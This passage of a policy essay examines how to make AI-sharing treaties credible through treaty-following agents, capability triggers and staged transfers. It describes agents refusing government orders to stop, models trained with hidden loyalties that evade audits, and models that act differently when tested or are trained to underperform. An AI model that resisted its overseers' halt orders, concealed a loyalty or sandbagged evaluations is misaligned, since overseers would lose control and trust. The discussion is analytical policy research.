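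The first of these clues will weaken as AI does more of the research. The British would have noticed if Los Alamos had moved, but a dozen trusted engineers with a copy of the weights and a large data centre might be enough to start a second AI project. The chips would be harder to hide than the people. Partners should therefore place some staff where the project receives its chips and allocates computing time, even though researchers might find those jobs dull. They should also compare what those staff see with technical checks on how the chips are used.

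In a seizure, soldiers could cut the telephone lines and then escort every foreigner out of the building in an afternoon. Partners could plan for this by having their staff report home every day. If the reports stopped, the partners would know to withhold the next weekly licence for the chips.

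## AI agents built to obey a treaty

A leader who wants to break a promise needs people to carry out the breach, and some of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could soon do much of this work instead. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 3*, argued that such agents make promises about the time after advanced AI hard to believe. The argument has four premises:

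1. States and companies can act only through agents, whether people or machines.
2. After advanced AI arrives, AI agents will do much of their work.
3. An AI agent that serves only its owner's interests will have reason to get round any promise that costs the owner something.
4. The other party cannot be confident that the owner's agents will carry out the agreement.

The other party will therefore be very reluctant to sign.

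O'Keefe's example is a deal between two companies, X and Y, that lead the race to AGI. They consider splitting the profits and adopting the same minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race. But X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create another one that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process, so that X could not win in court at any reasonable cost. Because X foresees these problems, the deal falls through.

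Both companies could promise that all their advanced agents will obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on them. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the agents. Any ambiguity in the agreement would count in favour of tighter limits, and neither company could use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both had equal access to it. O'Keefe thinks this would make a deal much more likely, though probably not watertight.

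The third premise is the most debatable, because an agent that simply follows orders will keep a promise if its owner wants to. But obedient agents could still make promises easier to break. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that such agents would have no moral objections, would be less likely to leak, and would have little reason to fear prison or foreign sanctions. It cites research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did. A government could also claim afterwards that its agents had acted without orders, and its partners would find this hard to disprove.

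### How a treaty-following agent would work

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. Before accepting a task, the agent would look for treaty provisions that the task might violate, consider the plausible readings of each, and estimate the likelihood of a breach. If the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest another approach.

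They say this could potentially make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". They consider current agents too brittle and unreliable for the scheme and have more capable ones in mind. The scheme would need a text the parties agree on, a way to interpret it, and training that makes agents obey it. Partners would also need proof that the agents at work are the ones they inspected, and some protection against the government retraining those agents.

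### The text and its interpretation

AI agents can read much longer documents than diplomats usually produce, so the treaty could set out duties in great detail, even for individual data centres. It should also state that it covers the parties' AI agents. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might reason that treaties bind only states.

Drafters might do better to keep the penalties in a separate document. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that stating a penalty could lead them to weigh it against the benefit of breaking the rule, and then break the rule. An agent that read what its government would forfeit for a missed delivery might similarly decide that missing the delivery was worth the forfeit.

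A lack of legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AI agents interpreting a treaty. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a prestigious student contest in international law. The entries received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation.

Bias towards the agent's own government may be harder to fix. A common training method rewards models for answers that people like, and Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that this could lead an agent to adopt a strained reading of the treaty that suits its government. Governments may even want this, since they expect it of their own lawyers. A country could also publish large amounts of slanted legal commentary online to influence how agents read the treaty. The parties could respond by limiting agents to an authenticated set of documents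 and appointing a tribunal to settle disputed meanings and rule on hypothetical cases.

### Whether training makes agents obey

Telling a model to follow the rules is not enough to ensure that it does. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that instructions raised average compliance with the law only from 31% to 44% in its 2026 tests, and the best model reached 70%. Every model also did things that its maker's policy forbids, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, compliance under identical conditions varied by 46 percentage points between models, and demands from managers caused large failures. The effect of managers' demands is particularly worrying for partners, because a president's order to breach a treaty would be the same kind of demand.

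Nobody had trained these models to follow a particular treaty, so models trained to do so might do much better. *BMMS* (2026), which tests models against their makers' published rules, gives some grounds for hope. Claude Haiku broke none of Anthropic's absolute rules in 88 attempts to make it do so, while the older GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160 attempts. But a newer OpenAI model broke OpenAI's absolute rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two Claude models tested on the same rules. A model can therefore follow its own developer's rules less well than a rival's model does, so partners should test the agents even if the project says it has trained them thoroughly.

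An agent that obeyed the treaty in all 88 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, it could breach the treaty 30 times in a year if it faced 1,000 similar temptations. Partners could probably tolerate an occasional late delivery, but they could not rely on an agent that usually obeyed the treaty and gave way when the president insisted.

### Inspecting for a hidden loyalty

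The leading state might deliberately train an agent that would pass every inspection but obey the president when it mattered. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied how well auditors could find such hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses per run. Its best tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped less.

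*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside tests seldom detect a narrow secret loyalty, even if auditors know whom it serves, and that checking the training data works better. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might find more, but a government with the world's best AI developers could probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers did. Partners should therefore insist on watching the agents' training, perhaps through their own staff on the project, instead of examining only the finished model.

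Inspectors should still test the finished model. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's published rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then puts models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Inspectors could do the same with a treaty and repeat the tests for each new version of the agents. The results would not be conclusive, because Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. An agent's written reasoning is not conclusive either. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method to reach their answers.

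Sealed chips could later confirm that the approved model was the one running. A government might still try to run other agents in a hidden data centre or through a private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide a data centre, because others could find it through espionage or its electricity use. But they leave open whether partners could verify that every agent a government used was following the treaty.

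### A president orders the updates to stop

Suppose the treaty obliges the project to send its partners an updated model on the first of every month, and AI agents handle the deliveries. The project's lead has grown, and the president orders the agents to stop but gives no notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

The agents find no exception in the treaty and refuse. They could have obeyed the treaty by doing nothing if the president had ordered a forbidden cyberattack, but here they would have to keep sending updates against orders. Officials could prevent this by switching the agents off or unplugging a cable. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to keep the power to halt their agents immediately, so the agents' refusal would not guarantee that the partners received anything.

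Building the agents to obey the treaty would still make a secret breach harder. The president would need people willing to shut down the agents, and any of them might leak. The partners would notice the missing update on the first of the month. They could then demand the weights held in escrow, or withhold the next licence for the chips.

The penalty would be much larger if the treaty required all the project's agents to stop work while an update was overdue. Based on METR's estimates for Anthropic, a similar project would lose about 40% of its speed without its agents. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty would grow as the project relied more on AI.

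The president might avoid a confrontation by giving lawful notice of withdrawal. The agents would keep sending updates until the notice period ended and the treaty no longer required them. Or government lawyers might declare the treaty suspended, much as they excused Trump from a notice period before he left the Open Skies Treaty. The drafters could guard against this by telling agents to disregard any suspension that the tribunal had not confirmed.

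Officials could also divide the breach among several agents. One agent might reclassify the newest model as an internal research tool while another removed internal tools from the delivery list. Each might judge its own task lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect this problem when several agents work together.

### If the government trains new agents

The government would still have the weights of the agents that refused, so it could try to retrain them. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models hidden behaviours with modest amounts of extra training, and removing an agent's obedience to a treaty might be similarly easy. The government could also use a model that anyone can download, which in 2026 would have put it only about four months behind the best closed models.

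A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 is a partial precedent. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). The Pentagon demanded that the company allow every lawful use and labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in separate proceedings, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

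The limits in that dispute came from a company's terms, not a treaty, so the case offers little evidence of how a court would treat an international obligation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another provider. A treaty would have to remove that option to make a promise to share AI nearly irrevocable.

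Maas and Olasunkanmi consider whether treaty-following agents could ensure that all later models also follow the treaty. They acknowledge that the agents might need more access and authority than most states would accept, and that this power would be dangerous if the agents proved misaligned.

Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind The Gap* that a model checking its own actions is not a structural constraint, and that real control comes from limiting what the model can access. They also stress that a language model predicts text and does not deliberate like a judge. This second point matters less, because partners care about what the agents do, not how they decide to do it. But the point about access is strong, because a government that controls the computers can replace any agent that refuses. If the chips ran only models that the partners had approved, the government could not run replacement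 agents on them. Revoking the promise would then be about as hard as bypassing the chips' restrictions or replacing the chips.

### Whether an AI should be able to refuse a government

An AI that kept sending a country's most valuable technology abroad, against the orders of its elected government, would look much like an AI out of control. Suppose hackers have broken into a partner's data centre, and the president orders a halt to updates so that the hackers can't steal the next one. An agent that treated this order as a breach of the treaty would send the update anyway, and the hackers could steal it. Even supporters of law-following AI, whom Maas and Olasunkanmi quote, accept that an agent might reach a radically unorthodox legal conclusion and be ready to act on it.

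One reply is that an AI willing to obey any order is dangerous too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that ignore the law could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. A president could use such agents against citizens as easily as against foreign partners. This is a good argument for agents that refuse to take part in a coup, which only requires them to do nothing. It is a weaker argument for agents that continue an activity after their government has told them to stop.

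Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal includes safeguards. Governments would agree on the treaty's text, human judges could have the final say on its meaning, and each state could halt its own agents. The power to halt them makes the agents much safer, but it also lets a president stop the deliveries.

The treaty could instead let the leading state switch its agents off at any time but require the partners' consent before it ran different ones. In the hacking example, the president could stop the updates immediately, and the partners would probably agree to a pause. A president who reneged would be left with approved chips but no agents that would use them for the project. Since a false alarm could also halt the project, the treaty might allow a week's pause in deliveries before the other agents had to stop work.

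## Promises triggered by AI capability milestones

A treaty can postpone its largest obligations until AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, the leading state might promise to give its partners a working copy of its best model once AI can do most AI research unaided, and to keep sole control until then.

A promise triggered by an AI capability milestone has four parts: a measure, which is the level of ability that triggers the promise; a judge, who decides whether AI has reached that level; an action that the leading state must then take; and a deadline for taking it. Suppose a treaty requires the leading state to deliver a model's weights within thirty days after a panel of nine scientists finds that the model can do an AI researcher's work for a month without help. If the treaty named no panel, the leading state could deny that its model was good enough. If the treaty set no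 deadline, the state could accept the finding and still claim to be preparing the delivery a year later.

These promises appeal to negotiators because they don't require anyone to give anything up at signing. They also allow people with different expectations to agree. A president who thinks AGI is decades away gives up little by promising to share it, while partners who expect it in three years believe they have won a great deal.

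The weakness of a promise triggered by a capability milestone is that the same advance in AI makes the promise fall due and makes sole control more valuable, so the leader must keep the promise when it has the most to gain by breaking it. AI companies have made several promises of this kind, and by 2026 some of the milestones were close enough to be a practical concern.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

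When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from there. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so Microsoft risked losing access just as the technology became most valuable.

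OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract worth billions. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was more precise, but someone would still have had to make a forecast, because the definition depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

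OpenAI also had an interest in whether AGI had been reached, because declaring it would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the terms so that any such declaration would need to be "verified by an independent expert panel" (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). They also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

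OpenAI and Microsoft said on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, they replaced the remaining milestone with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause had ended, six months after the companies had announced a panel to apply it.

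Microsoft and OpenAI both agreed to the change, so neither broke a promise. But even with excellent lawyers and a shared interest in avoiding a fight over AGI, they ended up preferring dates to a capability milestone. Microsoft could also be flexible because it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI and would profit from its success anyway. Partner states without such a stake would have more to lose from a badly defined milestone.

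### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The measure is a forecast about a rival, so OpenAI would have to guess how far along the rival was. The charter names no judge and sets no deadline. OpenAI could also avoid the obligation by deciding that no rival was sufficiently value-aligned, which a company may sincerely believe after years of competing with another.

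The charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, and the company does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise. But a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, the day before the Microsoft amendment, leaves it out. It says only that OpenAI expects at times to need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It promises transparency about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not explain the omission. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares the two documents and finds OpenAI less concerned with AGI than it was in 2018.

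Even the original promise required less of OpenAI than a sharing treaty would require of a leading state. OpenAI would have had to help a competitor only when that competitor was about to win the race, and by then OpenAI would have given up less by helping, whereas a leading state would have to share while it was still ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

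In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its models would give little help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, including filters that block dangerous requests. It considered the burden reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy like this one (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). This is an insider's view, but it is good evidence that a trigger can work when the burden of acting is manageable.

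The next levels would have been far more demanding. People generally took them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. On 24 February 2026, the company published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

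Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, so crossing one did little to persuade others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

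Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but argues that Anthropic still broke promises and made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to change course. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

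Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors did not adopt similar limits, but he accepts that the company gave people the impression of a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody expected the company to keep.

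The new policy still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic's board can change this promise too, in consultation with a trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

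A treaty would solve part of Anthropic's problem, because its rivals would be under the same rules. It would also require other governments' consent to any change. Anthropic said it feared falling behind if it kept its promise, but a leading state might be tempted to break its promise because it was so far ahead that it no longer needed others to keep theirs.

### Triggers in proposed treaties

Most proposed AI treaties use triggers to restrict development, and these triggers usually measure computing power instead of capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and offers its own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Any developer whose training run exceeded a computing threshold would have to accept audits of its models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the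 audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

Computing is easier to measure than ability, but there is little agreement on where to set the threshold. The proposals in the review would start regulation at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. Forethought's threshold of 10^27 is a million times the lowest of these. Some proposals have several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 operations, and would prohibit anyone from training above 2.5 × 10^25. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that upper limit in about a week. A treaty with such low thresholds would require the leading state to give up a great deal immediately, so its government would be much less willing to sign.

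A computing threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^26 in three years, well below Forethought's limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest threshold, want governments to meet at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months.

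Each revision gives the leading country another chance to weaken the treaty. Forethought's draft lets the project change the computing limit and, if necessary, appoint an expert committee to decide when AGI has arrived. Neither is on the draft's list of major decisions, so the draft, read literally, would let the United States raise the limit and choose the committee with its own 52% of the votes. The founders should add both to the list, or let people with no share in the project choose the committee.

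Governments may also reject triggers for the same reason Anthropic did. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A rule that applied to both countries would meet this objection in principle. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared rules of their own in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Somebody would still need to measure those steps.

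### Knowing when AI has reached a milestone

A test saturates when models score too well for it to distinguish between levels of ability. This happened with Anthropic's biology tests. By February 2026, its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

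The researcher Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests that evaluators first identify what evidence would persuade a government to act, then design tests to produce it. One such test is a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with AI's help. Such trials are convincing but slow, and a leader could insist on waiting for the results.

A treaty could instead make the leader prove that AI had not reached the milestone. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in October 2024, when it began requiring an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, so it introduced the stricter safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were necessary. A leading state might accept such a rule for modest obligations, but it would probably refuse to hand over its most valuable technology just because it could not prove that AI was still below the milestone.

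The leader could also hide what its model can do. Small changes to the wording of a test can greatly affect the score, so officials who wanted a low score could word the questions badly, or they could train the model to fail. An outside judge would need deep access to the model to catch this, and governments may not allow foreigners that access. Scholefield and colleagues report an expectation that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, with other institutes accepting the results. In that case, an American agency would judge whether a model developed in the United States had triggered the country's obligation.

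Even an honest judge may feel pressure to decide in its own favor. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls about its models, but he described an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that they lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would have required a pause if they had them. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under the Microsoft clause, since it would have gained by declaring AGI. Partner states waiting to receive a model would also be poor judges, because they would gain from an early declaration.

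Parties can also disagree about what a milestone means. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In October 2026, METR estimated that the company's pace had doubled, but that AI alone had increased it by a factor of only about 1.7. If METR's "old" pace matches the 2018–2024 rate, the company had reached the threshold by the first figure but not by the second. A leading state would prefer the second, because it would delay the state's obligation to share.

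Finally, the judge may be assessing the wrong model. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its public GPT-6 Astra, had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Anyone who measured the company's progress by its products would have missed this. The treaty should therefore cover any model the project has trained, and the deadline should run from the date the model reaches the milestone, not the date the project announces it. Inspectors would need access to internal models and their training records.

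### Early triggers, late triggers and dates

The timing of a milestone affects whether the leader will keep the promise. Suppose the gain from reneging starts at 10 and doubles every year, while the penalty stays at 20. The leader will keep a promise that falls due in the first or second year but renege on one that falls due in the third, when the gain is 40.

A promise tied to an early trigger, such as AI doubling the speed of AI research, would be more credible than one tied to a late trigger. It would also give partners time to build data centres and train staff before the lead became overwhelming. The drawback is the risk of a false alarm, in which the leader gives away a model's weights because it passed the test, but the model turns out to be much less important than expected. The leader will therefore demand a higher threshold or offer less. Early triggers suit actions that would do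 little harm after a false alarm, such as admitting more inspectors or starting to build a data centre abroad.

A late trigger avoids most false alarms. But Forethought's definition of AGI, which covers essentially all economically useful tasks, is much stricter than some others. An AI could fail to meet it because it was bad at plumbing, yet be far better than people at designing weapons or running a research laboratory. By the time it met the definition, the leader might have had sole control of a decisive technology for years. A late trigger is safer for partners if the leader has already given up the means to refuse, for example by placing the weights in escrow.

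A calendar date needs no test or judge, and the leader cannot hide it or dispute its definition. But it may come too early or too late if AI develops at an unexpected speed. Forethought combines a date with a milestone by requiring permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The date is a backstop in case AGI arrives late or the judge fails to recognise it, but it is so distant that a leader could still gain a lot by preventing a declaration of AGI.

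| AGI arrives | Deadline if the judge declares it at once | Deadline if the judge never declares it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 | 2045 | 12 years |
| 2032 | 2037 | 2045 | 8 years |
| 2038 | 2043 | 2045 | 2 years |
| 2042 | 2045 | 2045 | None |

A backstop in 2035 would reduce the longest of these delays to two years. Microsoft and OpenAI chose a much closer backstop in 2025, when they agreed that the rights to research methods would end by 2030 at the latest. The leading state would object that AGI might not exist by 2035 and that permanent terms would then be premature. The treaty could let the members postpone the date if most of the partners agreed.

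The draft also does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. They would presumably continue under the interim terms, which favour Washington, so it could get what it wanted by stalling. Partners would be better protected if missing the deadline automatically changed those terms, for example by giving each founder an equal vote from the next day. Washington would then have a reason to negotiate, at least as long as it felt bound by the votes.

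## Transfer in stages, each conditional on verification

A promise with a single trigger requires the leader to make its whole concession at once, and a handover on a fixed date falls due whatever the other side has done. A conditional schedule instead divides the concession into stages, each of which begins only after someone certifies that both sides completed the previous one.

### How a conditional schedule works

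Suppose the leading state opens its data centres to inspectors, and the partners stop their own training runs above an agreed size. Once an inspectorate has checked both steps and issued a certificate, the next stage begins, and the partners get access to the leader's newest model.

If every party must agree that a stage is complete, the leader can halt the schedule at whichever stage suits it best. An independent inspectorate avoids this, provided it examines the leader's performance as well as the partners'.

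The treaty must also settle what happens if no certificate arrives. The parties could pause, return to the previous stage or impose a penalty. A pause is fair if the parties are acting in good faith, but it rewards a leader who already has what it wanted. Returning to the previous stage works only for steps that a party can undo. The leader can cut off access to a model in minutes, but inspectors will still know what they saw.

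A side's exposure at any stage is what it would have given up for nothing if the other side withdrew at that point. The order of the steps is a separate problem from their size, because even small steps can leave one side badly exposed if they come in the wrong order. American and Soviet diplomats argued about the order of steps in 1946.

### Who would go first in 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy and told it to work in stages. The State Department asked five consultants to design a system of control, and in March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

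The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. A country that ran such a plant itself would be in breach of the agreement, so inspectors would not have to guess what the plant was for.

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they thought it bad tactics to imply distrust of other countries. Acheson's committee insisted. One member, Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had a large army. The sequence they settled on was roughly this:

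| Stage | What the Authority would take over | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing | Enough theory for other countries to judge the plan |
| Founding of the Authority | Uranium and thorium supplies | Most of the remaining science |
| Industrial production | Plants that make bomb material | Engineering know-how |
| Explosives | Weapons research | How to build a bomb |

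The United States could not take back what it disclosed. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. But the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. The committee set no date for ending American bomb production.

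The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after a system of control was working and the nations had agreed on punishments for violators. Baruch (1946) also insisted in *The Baruch Plan* that no country should be able to veto its own punishment, because a country that seized an Authority plant might have a bomb within twelve months. He wanted the charter to fix the stages, but he proposed no dates.

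Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and destroy all stocks within three months, according to a cable the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent that evening. A committee would consider policing and sanctions separately.

Under the American sequence of stages, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry while American factories went on making bombs. The majority's plan let the commission decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union could expect to be outnumbered on the commission. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept both its bombs and what it had learned about Soviet uranium and industry.

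Under the sequence the Soviets proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspector had entered the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that nothing could guarantee a second agreement on control. Without that agreement, the United States would have given up its main weapon while facing a larger Soviet army. President Truman told Baruch in July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that nobody else could arm.

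Some Americans understood the Soviet objection. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, warned Truman that continued bomb production and other military preparations must make American talk of peace look like lip service. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), he asked for a treaty that set out "a definite sequence of events". Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, disagreed. He thought Gromyko's offer was disingenuous and obscured the real issue, inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

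Gromyko's draft exposed the United States to less risk than it appeared to. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), and the draft did not require it to dismantle its plants. An American delegate later objected that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside the bombs. He was right, but the United States could have used that fuel to rebuild its bombs well before the Soviet Union finished its first.

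A better sequence might not have saved the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians largely think Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions, because the team expected failure to leave the United States dominant for decades. Truman also expected a long monopoly, mainly because of General Groves's advice, but it ended in 1949.

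Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but his diplomats would accept only periodic visits to declared sites. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

A schedule can help two sides that want a deal but fear going first. It helps much less when each side would rather keep or build its own weapon. In an AI project, partners should be especially wary of a schedule that sets dates for their own concessions but delays the leader's until control is "adequate".

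### The Iran deal

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal went much further, because both sides carried out its early stages. Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, together known as the E3/EU+3. The timetable in *Annex V*, by the E3/EU+3 and Iran, has five named days. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the dates of the early ones.

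| Named day | Date | What had to happen first | What followed, or was due to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | Negotiators finished the text | The UN Security Council received a draft resolution |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Ninety days passed after the Council's endorsement | The United States and the EU prepared sanctions relief; Iran began cutting back |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | Inspectors verified Iran's cuts | The main nuclear sanctions stopped applying |
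| Transition Day | October 2023 | Eight years passed, or inspectors concluded sooner that all Iran's nuclear material was peaceful | More EU sanctions would end; the US government would seek repeal of its own |
| Termination Day | October 2025 | Ten years passed without UN sanctions returning | The Council would close the case |

The timetable settled who should go first. On Adoption Day, the United States and the EU issued legal orders for sanctions relief that would take effect only on Implementation Day. Iran could see the signed orders before it dismantled anything, and the other side gave up nothing until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had checked the work.

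Iran removed about two thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran's stock of heavy water, which is used in some reactors, slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit twice in 2016, and Iran corrected this.

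President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had found no serious breach and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) had urged full implementation on the agreed timetable. He could leave easily because American sanctions laws were still in force. His predecessor had only waived them, and the United States had promised to seek their repeal on Transition Day, which was still more than five years away when Trump withdrew. American sanctions were fully back by November 2018.

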